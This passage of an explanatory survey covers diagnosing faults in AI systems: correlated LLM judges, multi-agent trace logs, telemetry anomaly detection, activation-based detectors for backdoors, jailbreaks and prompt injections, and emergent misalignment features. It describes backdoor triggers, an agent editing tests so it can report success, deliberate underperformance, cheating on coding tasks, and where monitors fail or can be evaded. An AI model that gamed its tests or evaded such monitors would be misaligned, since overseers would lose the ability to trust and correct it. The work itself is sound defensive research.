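With a correlation ρ of 0.391, *k* = 9 judges are equivalent to *n*ₑ = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because *n*ₑ cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

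Choosing judges from different companies is only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which added vision to a related text model, picked the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and in a larger dataset so did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found the same among the latest models, which are newer than those Kim's group tested.

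*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share a fault. If two good forecasters both give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors will be identical whatever the outcome, even though neither forecaster has a fault.

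A judge that shares an error with the model it checks will accept the wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the judge and the agent it checks have the same base model, every test between them could therefore miss a training fault in that model.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before choosing how to combine the votes. Adding a check that works differently should also help, as the radar did for the deer. If a coding agent reports that its program passes all tests, running the tests gives better evidence than asking three more models whether the report looks right.

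### A pricing agent with rarely visited situations

A single agent may have no second module to compare with, but its operator can compare its current behavior with its earlier behavior. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, studied this with a simulated agent that sets hotel room prices based on the time, the number of rooms left and the market state. They divided these situations into 24 components (four periods, two inventory levels and three market states) and ran the agent at three demand levels, for a total of 72 units. A fault in their experiment shifts the price by one step in some of a component's situations.

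The operator in this setup sees only summaries of the agent's prices, not a record of every decision. The agent's earlier prices also affect which situations it faces later. When demand is high, for example, rooms sell quickly, so the agent rarely has to price a nearly empty hotel shortly before the date of the stay. If the fault affects only that situation, and that situation never comes up, the summaries look the same as those of a healthy agent. A better diagnosis algorithm can't help, because the data contain no evidence of the fault.

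Zhu and Chang therefore check whether a unit gets enough traffic before they look for a fault in it. A unit qualifies only if the fault-free agent visited it at least 12 times in at least 14 of 15 batches of simulated runs. Of the 72 units, 55 qualified. The current data must pass a similar check, batch by batch, which one more unit failed. The method abstains on units that fail either check, so the operator learns that there is too little evidence instead of getting a misleading all-clear.

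The 55 units covered 20 of the 24 components. When Zhu and Chang compared the fault-free agent with itself, none of the 20 gave a stable false alarm, meaning one that appeared in at least 14 of the 15 batches. With only 20 components, the true rate of stable false alarms could still be as high as 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. One stable false alarm would have raised this bound to 21.6 percent, above the 20 percent limit they had set in advance.

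Even in a component with enough traffic, the method could miss a fault because it might affect only a few of the visits. When about 15 percent of a component's visits involved a wrong price, the method detected the fault in none of the 54 remaining units. At about 50 percent it detected 35 or 37, depending on how the researchers had chosen the affected situations, and at 95 percent it detected all 54. The share of affected visits predicted detection better than the number of affected situations did. This suggests that if a chatbot had a fault in handling one unusual kind of request, the fault could go unnoticed in daily averages for a long time, even if the answers to those requests were always wrong.

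Zhu and Chang originally intended to show that an exact search for minimal hitting sets locates faults better than a greedy search, which is faster but may miss the best solution. In 12 development scenarios, the two searches chose identical components every time, and both found exactly the right ones in nine. They agreed because some of the tests changed a single component and checked for a response in that same component. A positive result was therefore a conflict with only one member, which identifies the faulty component without any search. The comparison would be informative only with conflicts that remain ambiguous. The General Diagnostic Engine's method of choosing the next measurement would also be useful in those cases.

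The study shows, for one simulator and one type of fault, when this kind of data can reveal that a fault is present. The main experiment did not include localization, so the study doesn't establish how accurately the method can locate a fault.

### Correct answers from broken teams of agents

The logs of a team of agents contain the messages between the agents as well as the final answer. Anthropic needed such logs for its Research system, in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that users complained the system missed easily found information. The engineers couldn't tell whether bad search queries, poorly chosen sources or failing tools were responsible until they added detailed tracing to the live system.

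Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, measured how much such records help. Han built small teams in which source agents pass reports to an aggregator, which decides on an answer, and a submitter carries it out. The four mechanisms that can break are the delivery of reports, the rules for which reports count, the storage of shared information, and the conversion of the decision into an action. Rerunning a whole team with a broken mechanism would also change what the language models write, so Han froze each run just before the mechanism acted, then continued it in three versions, with the mechanism intact, broken, and restored. Running 72 tasks on each of four software frameworks gave 288 runs with a known fault.

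A language model then had to name the broken mechanism in each of the 288 runs. It succeeded in 76 runs (26 percent) when given only the agents' public messages and the final action, and in 182 (63 percent) when also given internal records, such as what each agent had actually received. On 64 other cases that only resembled a fault, it raised two false alarms without the internal records and one with them, so the improvement didn't come from naming a fault more readily.

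The public outputs showed almost nothing except rejected actions. The internal records showed every delivery fault, but the model still missed most faults in storage and in the rules for deciding which reports count.

Faults in those rules are especially hard to notice because the answer may still be right. In one task, two independent reports, each with a weight of 2, supported the answer "Beta", and two reports, each with a weight of 3, supported "Delta". The Delta reports were copies of the same news story and should have been counted once, so Beta should have won by 4 to 3. The broken mechanism counted both, which put Delta ahead by 6 to 4. The team still answered Beta because the aggregator's instructions repeated the rule and it removed the duplicate itself. The answer was correct in 43 of the 72 runs with this type of fault, and in 58 when Han gave the models more room to finish their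 answers. An operator who only investigates wrong answers would miss these faults until the aggregator also failed to catch a duplicate.

Han's definition of a diagnosis resembles consistency-based diagnosis. A fault is established if every run that fits the records contains it, and ruled out if none does. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". A missing record doesn't show that an event didn't happen. Livingstone 2, for example, raised a false alarm over commands it never received. Under Han's definition, deleting records can turn a verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it.

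With a generic prompt, the language model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the records did not support one. When the prompt defined what counts as a fault and specified which records can establish it, the model did so in only 53 of 533 such cases. The second figure covers only the answers that the model completed, about 78 percent of the total, and the comparison was inconclusive by the criteria Han had set beforehand.

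The improvement also transferred poorly to a system that Han hadn't built. With the detailed prompt, deleting irrelevant records left the verdict unchanged, as it should, in all 287 valid cases from Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 cases from a workflow by other developers. The model still answered "unknown" in that workflow whenever the decisive record was missing. These results all come from a single family of models, tested with one fault at a time.

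Han also examined 156 published traces from other multi-agent systems. None contained enough information to establish any of the four faults. Nine contained only enough to rule out a narrow kind of delivery fault, and the other 147 were inconclusive. Operators who want to locate such faults therefore have to decide in advance which internal records to keep.

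## Anomaly detection on a language model's activations

The operator of a language model can record its activations during ordinary, trusted use and raise an alarm when new activations look different. This requires examples of nominal behavior, but no list of faults or description of what each part does. Operators can therefore use it on a single model, even though they have no second module to compare it with and nobody can write down what each layer should output. Spacecraft engineers have tried the same approach on telemetry, where false alarms have been the main obstacle.

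### Learned predictors of spacecraft telemetry

A limit check misses any fault whose readings stay within the limits. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz et al., 2024) gives the example of a sensor that sticks at a plausible value. Conventional onboard software usually detects such a fault only when its consequences push another reading out of limits. A model of normal behavior could reveal the fault sooner, but someone has to write that model. A neural network can instead learn from past telemetry to predict the next reading.

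Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, describe a detector of this kind from JPL, now known as Telemanom. It trains one network for each telemetry channel. The network receives the channel's recent values and information about the commands sent to the spacecraft, and predicts the next value. The detector then computes the residual and smooths it over time, because even a normal change can cause a brief spike if it is abrupt. It raises an alarm when the smoothed residual exceeds

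ε = μ + *z*σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent smoothed residuals. The detector tries several values of *z*, usually between 2 and 10. It picks the one for which removing everything above the threshold would shrink the mean and standard deviation the most, with a penalty for flagging many values. Each channel therefore gets its own threshold, and nobody has to set it by hand.

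The detector then removes weak alarms, a step called pruning. In the paper's example, two flagged stretches of data have peak residuals of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest residual outside them is 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23 percent, more than the required 10 percent, so the first stretch remains an anomaly. The drop from the second peak to the highest residual outside the stretches is 7 percent, so the detector reclassifies the second stretch as normal.

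In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Telemanom and several other methods on a total of 17.5 years of real telemetry from two missions. On six channels of the first mission, Telemanom found 89 percent of the events that engineers had marked, but its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was only about 15 percent. Pruning raised the precision to 99.9 percent but reduced the share of events found to 42 percent. Several simpler methods had a precision below 0.1 percent because noise and irregular sampling constantly set them off.

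Of the 844 events marked in the two missions, only 148 were anomalies. Another 690 were what the benchmark calls rare nominal events, such as planned maneuvers and calibrations. The same readings can belong to either group. For example, a reset is an anomaly unless the operators commanded it. None of the methods could explicitly tell the two groups apart, so the figures above count an alarm on either as correct. On the second mission, no method could accurately pick out nine real anomalies from the many rare nominal events.

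Earlier tools also raised false alarms. Hundman and colleagues report that two NASA software tools found every anomaly engineers had identified on one space shuttle flight, but also flagged many normal events. Deep Space 1, the probe that carried Livingstone, had a neural network that learned new alarm limits, but its computer had room to monitor only ten temperature sensors this way. Limit checks remained the most common method. *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (2025), a study from the Politecnico di Milano, concludes from simulated faults that learned detectors work best when added to classical methods.

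### The same output for a different reason

The corresponding idea for language models is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposed in 2022. It aims to flag cases where a model's output arises for a different reason than it did on trusted data.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass. In the trusted cases, it reports this because its program works, but in a new case, it does so because it has edited the tests. Even if the reports are identical, the computations behind them differ, so a detector with access to the activations might flag the new case. The operator could then discard the result or investigate it. This would not require fully understanding the model's reasoning or anticipating that an agent might edit its tests.

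Trusted examples play the role that the system description plays in consistency-based diagnosis. Nobody can directly measure why a model produces an output, so current detectors mostly measure how far its activations are from those on the trusted data. A different reason for the output will probably change the activations, but so will an unfamiliar topic or a harder question.

### The Mahalanobis distance

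Many of these detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the trusted data, taking into account how those data vary:

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Here *x* is the list of activations in the new case, and μ is the list of their averages over the trusted data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together.

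Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of 10 and 20 on the trusted data. Both have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is above its average the other usually is too. Each variance is 2² = 4, and the covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2. If the first activation deviates from its average by *a* and the second by *b*, the formula becomes

*D*² = (4*a*² − 6.4*ab* + 4*b*²) / 5.76

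In one new case the activations are 13 and 23, both 3 above average, so *D*² is 2.5 and *D* is about 1.6. In another they are 13 and 17, one 3 above average and the other 3 below, so *D*² is 22.5 and *D* is about 4.7. Separate limits on each activation would not distinguish the two cases, since every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. But if the trusted data follow a normal distribution, about 29 percent of normal cases have a *D* at least as large as in the first case, and only about one in 77,000 has a *D* at least as large as in the second.

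A real layer has thousands of activations. With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples. A common shortcut is the diagonal version, which ignores correlations and divides each activation's deviation by its standard deviation. This version is much easier to estimate, but it would give both cases above the same distance of 2.1.

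### Quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this kind of detector on models with a known fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and several other subjects.

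In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing that name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector had to flag the Bob-like cases without flagging the Alice-like ones just because the questions were harder or the names were unfamiliar. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks.

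The researchers tried many combinations of measurements and scoring rules. The measurements included raw activations and attribution, which is an estimate of how much each attention head influenced the answer. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case is more isolated than its nearest neighbors. The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors that learned only from trusted data, then the AUROC of the best one. An asterisk means the model hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of names.

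| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
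| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was unreliable on other tasks. For example, Llama had learned the faulty rule for city populations, but its detectors did little better than guessing.

The choice of detector also mattered a great deal. With Mistral on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution. Johnston and colleagues also tried methods that had access to the unlabeled test data. Such methods could help an operator improve a detector over time but not catch a fault the first time it occurs. Two of them scored 0.50 on the same task, and a third, quantum entropy, scored 0.81. But on sentiment, quantum entropy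 did better, scoring 0.98, while the attribution detector scored 0.43, worse than guessing. An operator who doesn't yet know what the fault looks like has no good way to choose between them.

Quantum entropy's average score across all tasks was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, which could suggest that more capable models are harder to monitor. However, Llama's individual scores average 0.79 only if they include the three tasks on which it hadn't learned the faulty behavior, where there was nothing to detect. Without those tasks, its average is 0.90. Some of the gap remains on the five tasks that both models had learned and that have a score for each, where Mistral averages 0.995 and Llama 0.87.

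It is also unclear what the detectors were responding to. On Mistral, quantum entropy flagged cases where the faulty rule gives the right answer almost as well as cases where it gives the wrong one, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.96. Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag these right answers, since they are right for the wrong reason. But some detectors also scored close to 1 on modular addition with Mistral, which hadn't learned to behave differently on that task. They must have detected some other difference between the prompts, most likely the kind of name, and may have done the same in other tasks.

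Most of the detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so running several at once may not be much safer than running one. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining activations and attribution did not improve the results.

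### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) monitor how a model's activations change from one layer to the next. They expect these changes to be fairly regular on ordinary inputs and to jump when an input pushes the model toward misbehavior.

The method first needs 200 ordinary prompts for calibration. For the last token of each prompt, it computes the change at every layer ℓ,

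δ_ℓ = *h*_(ℓ+1) − *h*_ℓ

where *h*_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ. It then scores this change with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance,

*s*_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

and converts each layer's score into a number of standard deviations above or below that layer's usual score. A model with 32 layers now has 32 numbers per prompt. The method combines them with the full Mahalanobis distance, so it can detect an unusual pattern across layers even if no single layer stands out. This covariance matrix has only 528 distinct entries, and a standard statistical correction makes the estimate more stable.

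The threshold is set so that 10 percent of the calibration prompts score above it. When the method scores each of these prompts, it leaves that prompt out of the final covariance matrix. In use, the method computes the score before the model writes its first word. If the score is above the threshold, the serving software returns a fixed message instead of an answer.

Min and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model has been trained to show when a prompt contains a trigger. For example, one model answered an ordinary question about databases with "You are stupid!" if the question contained the made-up word "BadMagic". The tests covered 56 combinations of seven kinds of trigger, two behaviors (insults and needless refusals) and four models. The table gives the average percentages of triggered prompts that the detector missed and of ordinary prompts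 that it blocked.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Ordinary prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2 | 12.5 |

These averages exclude one combination for Llama and one for the larger Qwen model. In each, the detector missed about 77 percent of triggered prompts. Including them raises the average miss rate to 9.4 percent for Llama and 6.8 percent for the larger Qwen.

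Without being given any examples of attacks, the same method also detected many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It flagged 92 to 100 percent of prompts that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, and 62 to 100 percent of prompts with a milder role-play, depending on the model. It also blocked 13 to 22 percent of ordinary prompts in these tests.

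Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model is processing, such as an email. In one example, a harmless email about a payment scored 3.5 on Llama, below the threshold of 5.2. The same email scored 19 with an added instruction to answer in cipher. The method caught every injection written as plain text. When the injection was malicious code inside a programming question, the method caught only 43 percent on Llama but all of them on the larger Qwen model.

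Monitoring takes very little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway, and it changed the model's speed by less than 0.1 percent. False alarms are a much bigger problem. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million conversations a day and a hundred faulty ones, blocking 15 percent of normal conversations would mean refusing about 150,000 legitimate requests a day, and at most about one alarm in 1,500 would be real. The method could still be useful for choosing which conversations get a slower and more accurate check, but hardly for blocking answers by itself.

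The average false alarm rate was above the 10 percent target for every model. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200. But random variation should sometimes produce a rate below the target, so there may be another cause. The averages μ_ℓ and standard deviations σ_ℓ come from all 200 prompts, including the one that the method leaves out of the covariance matrix, so the calibration prompts may look slightly more normal than new prompts. That would make the threshold too low.

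### Activation-matched finetuning

Telemanom learns to predict telemetry and examines the residual. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do something similar with a whole language model. An auditor receives a suspect model that may have a hidden behavior, and takes a second, publicly available model that is presumably clean. The auditor then trains the second model, the reference, to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. In its simplest form, the training minimizes the average over those prompts of

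Σ_ℓ ‖*h*_ℓ(reference) − *h*_ℓ(suspect)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behavior, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of test prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ. The better of two scores for most suspects adds up, over the layers, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations.

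The researchers used 3,000 to 30,000 real user prompts for the matching, without labels or answers. Their test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts each, which a language model had written without being told about any hidden behavior. But they added a few groups by specifying topics close to a trigger, which made the test somewhat easier than a real audit.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No test group contained exactly that trigger, but the group about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about 3 above. An auditor who saw these two groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger and test it.

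Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that all relevant groups are at the top. The eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while a random order would score 0.16 to 0.31. A model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions scored 0.87. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 1.00, but its training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so the reference may have detected only that the model was trained on coding tasks. The signal was weak for political censorship in two Chinese models. Qwen2.5 scored 0.30 and DeepSeek scored 0.22, while a random order would score 0.16.

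These figures aren't detection rates, and the study doesn't give a false alarm rate. Some groups will always rank highest, so an auditor who investigated the top 5 percent would examine 26 groups even if the model had no hidden behavior. The auditor can use the method to decide which groups to investigate first, but someone still has to investigate them.

Each suspect model requires its own training run, about as long as a short round of instruction training. All the experiments took tens of hours of GPU time, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. That is practical for an audit before release, although the auditor would have to repeat the training after the developer changed the model. The reference should be closely related to the suspect. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen suspects, the score for the ten highest-ranked groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to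 0.13 or less.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In a separate test, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt and ranked them by the same residual. The only text related to the backdoor ranked second, behind the number 13427, which was noise. An auditor would quickly dismiss the number, but a system that automatically blocked the highest-scoring texts would have blocked it first.

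Harmful requests can also look ordinary. When Min and colleagues gave Llama harmful requests in plain language, without any jailbreak, their detector flagged only 27 percent of them, compared with 13 percent of harmless prompts. A detector trained on labeled examples of harmful requests separated the two almost perfectly using the same model's internal states. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell the requests apart, but most harmful requests didn't make them unusual enough for the first detector to flag. An operator who knows which harm to look for is better off with a probe trained on that harm, and some companies use such probes in production. Anomaly detection is more useful for harms that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

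False answers are even harder to detect. Min and colleagues tested whether their score could predict which questions about common misconceptions a model would get wrong. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models, where 0.5 is chance. The detector runs before the model has written anything, so it processes only the question, and a question about a popular myth looks much like any other.

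### Misbehavior in the trusted data

The two backdoored models that Min and colleagues left out of their averages both sometimes insulted users even without the trigger. Their activations on ordinary and triggered prompts therefore nearly overlapped, so the detector had little to distinguish them by. Leaving these models out is reasonable for measuring how well the method detects dormant backdoors. But an operator with an unfamiliar model may not know that it has this fault, and the excluded models were the ones whose misbehavior had already spread to normal use.

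Activation-matched finetuning has the same limit. If the hidden behavior also occurs on common prompts, the reference learns to imitate it and the residual disappears. The method would miss flattery in a chatbot that flatters every user, because flattery would be part of the chatbot's nominal behavior.

These methods are therefore suited to faults from training that are usually dormant and become active in unusual circumstances. If a fault is always active, someone has to judge the trusted examples by an outside standard. Johnston and colleagues could do so because their questions had known answers. A person can check two hundred prompts, but must also read the model's answers, because an ordinary prompt can produce a bad answer.

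A fault that is absent from the trusted data can still escape detection, because training can shape a model's activations so that a detector misses the fault.

### When normal use drifts

A spacecraft's normal behavior changes as its parts age and its mission enters new phases. A chatbot's normal activations also change when students return to school, a new group of customers signs up, or the company connects it to a new tool. The activations then differ from the calibration data even though nothing is wrong with the model.

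Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to questions about emails or code, so they had to recalibrate on examples from each setting. A baseline can therefore be too narrow to cover even an ordinary task like reading email. Johnston and colleagues' science questions had a different kind of shift: the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. The trusted data therefore contained almost no normal cases with the answer "false", and even the best detector on Mistral reached only 0.64.

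An operator can update the baseline regularly, as Telemanom does by computing its threshold from recent residuals. But if a fault develops gradually, each update includes a little more of it in the baseline, making it harder to detect. A fixed baseline would keep the fault visible but would cause more false alarms as normal use changes. One compromise is to keep both baselines and have a person check a sample of recent conversations before adding them to the trusted data.

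Some changes are predictable. Telemanom receives the spacecraft's commands as an input, so it can learn that a certain command normally changes a reading. Similarly, the operator of a language model knows when a new tool or set of instructions will go live and could collect new calibration data for it beforehand, but has no such warning when users change what they ask about. Changing the model's weights changes its activations even on the same prompts, so the old calibration may no longer apply.

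### What an alarm reveals about location

Hundman and colleagues gave each telemetry channel its own network so that an alarm would identify the channel. An engineer knows which sensor the channel belongs to and what it measures, so the alarm narrows the search. The fault may still be elsewhere, as when a camera cover stays closed because its power supply has failed.

The layerwise method can similarly show which layers contributed most to an alarm. Min and colleagues report that jailbreaks mainly disturb early layers, prompt injections middle layers and backdoors late layers. However, the layer does not reliably indicate the type of problem. For half of the backdoors on Llama, the most informative layer was in the middle of the network. With prompt injections in programming questions, the largest changes came in late layers on three of the four models. An alarm from late layers could therefore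 mean either a backdoor or a prompt injection.

A layer can be disturbed without being faulty, because each layer works on what the earlier layers have produced. An odd input can cause a large change at layer 30 even if layer 30 processes it exactly as it would any similar input. Measuring the change between layers, instead of the activations themselves, removes what earlier layers have already added to the running total, but not their influence on what the next layer does.

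Activation-matched finetuning helps find the prompts that trigger a problem, but not the parts of the model that cause it. One of the suspect models favored left-leaning policies only if a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Separate groups of prompts related to each condition appeared near the top of the ranking, so an auditor could have found both halves of the trigger. The auditor could then have reproduced the behavior and perhaps blocked it with a filter. To repair the model, its developers would still have to find the internal cause, for example by looking for learned features that explain the behavior.

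## Tracing harmful behavior to features inside a fine-tuned model

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI traced harmful behavior in the company's chat model GPT-4o to a small set of learned features. They had caused the behavior themselves, using a method another group published earlier that year. The study therefore works as a fault injection test for a training fault, which the researchers then tried to isolate and recover from.

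### Insecure code as the injected fault

The method came from Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned chat models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small, specialized dataset. The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that each had a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) list praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

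The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of eight questions, but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's group fixed the 48 questions in advance and selected the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. The 6 percent figure is therefore the better estimate, and the rate in ordinary use would probably be even lower, because many of the questions invite misbehavior.

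Two control experiments suggested that the insecure code alone was not responsible. Models that Betley's group trained on secure code behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. But Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, and the models gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions were wrapped in text about preparing materials for a class.

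Diagnosing this fault, like any training fault, requires a separate description of intended behavior. For this, OpenAI's researchers used a grader, a copy of GPT-4o with a written rubric. It checked the answers to 44 of Betley's questions for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

To isolate the fault, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first needed a list of internal parts. They obtained one with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features:

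*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token and *b* is a constant. Each feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ, a fixed pattern across all the activations, and *a*ᵢ measures how active the feature is. The autoencoder learns to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly every *a*ᵢ at zero. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for a layer with 4,096 activations, but only about 64 features are active at a time. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o.

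Wang and colleagues then gave the 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had changed:

Δᵢ = mean *a*ᵢ (after) − mean *a*ᵢ (before)

This difference works like a residual, with the earlier model as the nominal model. The researchers averaged the difference over nine misaligned models and kept about 1,000 features with large increases.

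An increase doesn't show that a feature causes the misbehavior. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, for example, would probably also increase features that respond to cars. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the candidates by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes its answer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*ᵢ

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down. If turning a feature up makes the original model misbehave, and turning it down makes the misaligned model behave better, the feature can control the behavior. Strong steering can make a model's answers incoherent, so the researchers chose α so that at most 10 percent of them were. They ended up with ten features.

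### The toxic persona

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in the texts the researchers examined. It also responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Turning the feature up makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

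Wang and colleagues propose that the misbehavior spreads because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training texts. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character because that is an easy way to make those answers more likely, and the same character also affects the model's answers to other questions.

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the feature became more active even when just 5 percent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer who monitored the feature during training could therefore have noticed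 a problem that the test questions missed.

No single feature accounts for all of the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of misbehavior as steering with any one feature produced. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and that several of these are related to a helpful assistant and support good behavior. The fault therefore involves both overactive and underactive features.

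### The same search in four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four models with public weights. They compared each misaligned model with a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. They picked candidates by reading descriptions of the features that had changed most. The table shows how many candidates caused misalignment when turned up, the highest rate of misaligned answers from a single feature, and the highest rate from fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security answers.

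| Model | Candidates that worked | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 27% |

Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the model. But the size of a feature's increase didn't predict how well it worked for steering. The features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also didn't reliably suppress it in the misaligned versions of those models. A feature that can produce a symptom therefore may not be the cause of that symptom in a particular faulty model.

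The fault doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code became misaligned in both training runs. Each had more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent in much smaller models, probably in part because they trained them on bad advice, which tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code. The two groups also measured misalignment differently.

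### Persona vectors

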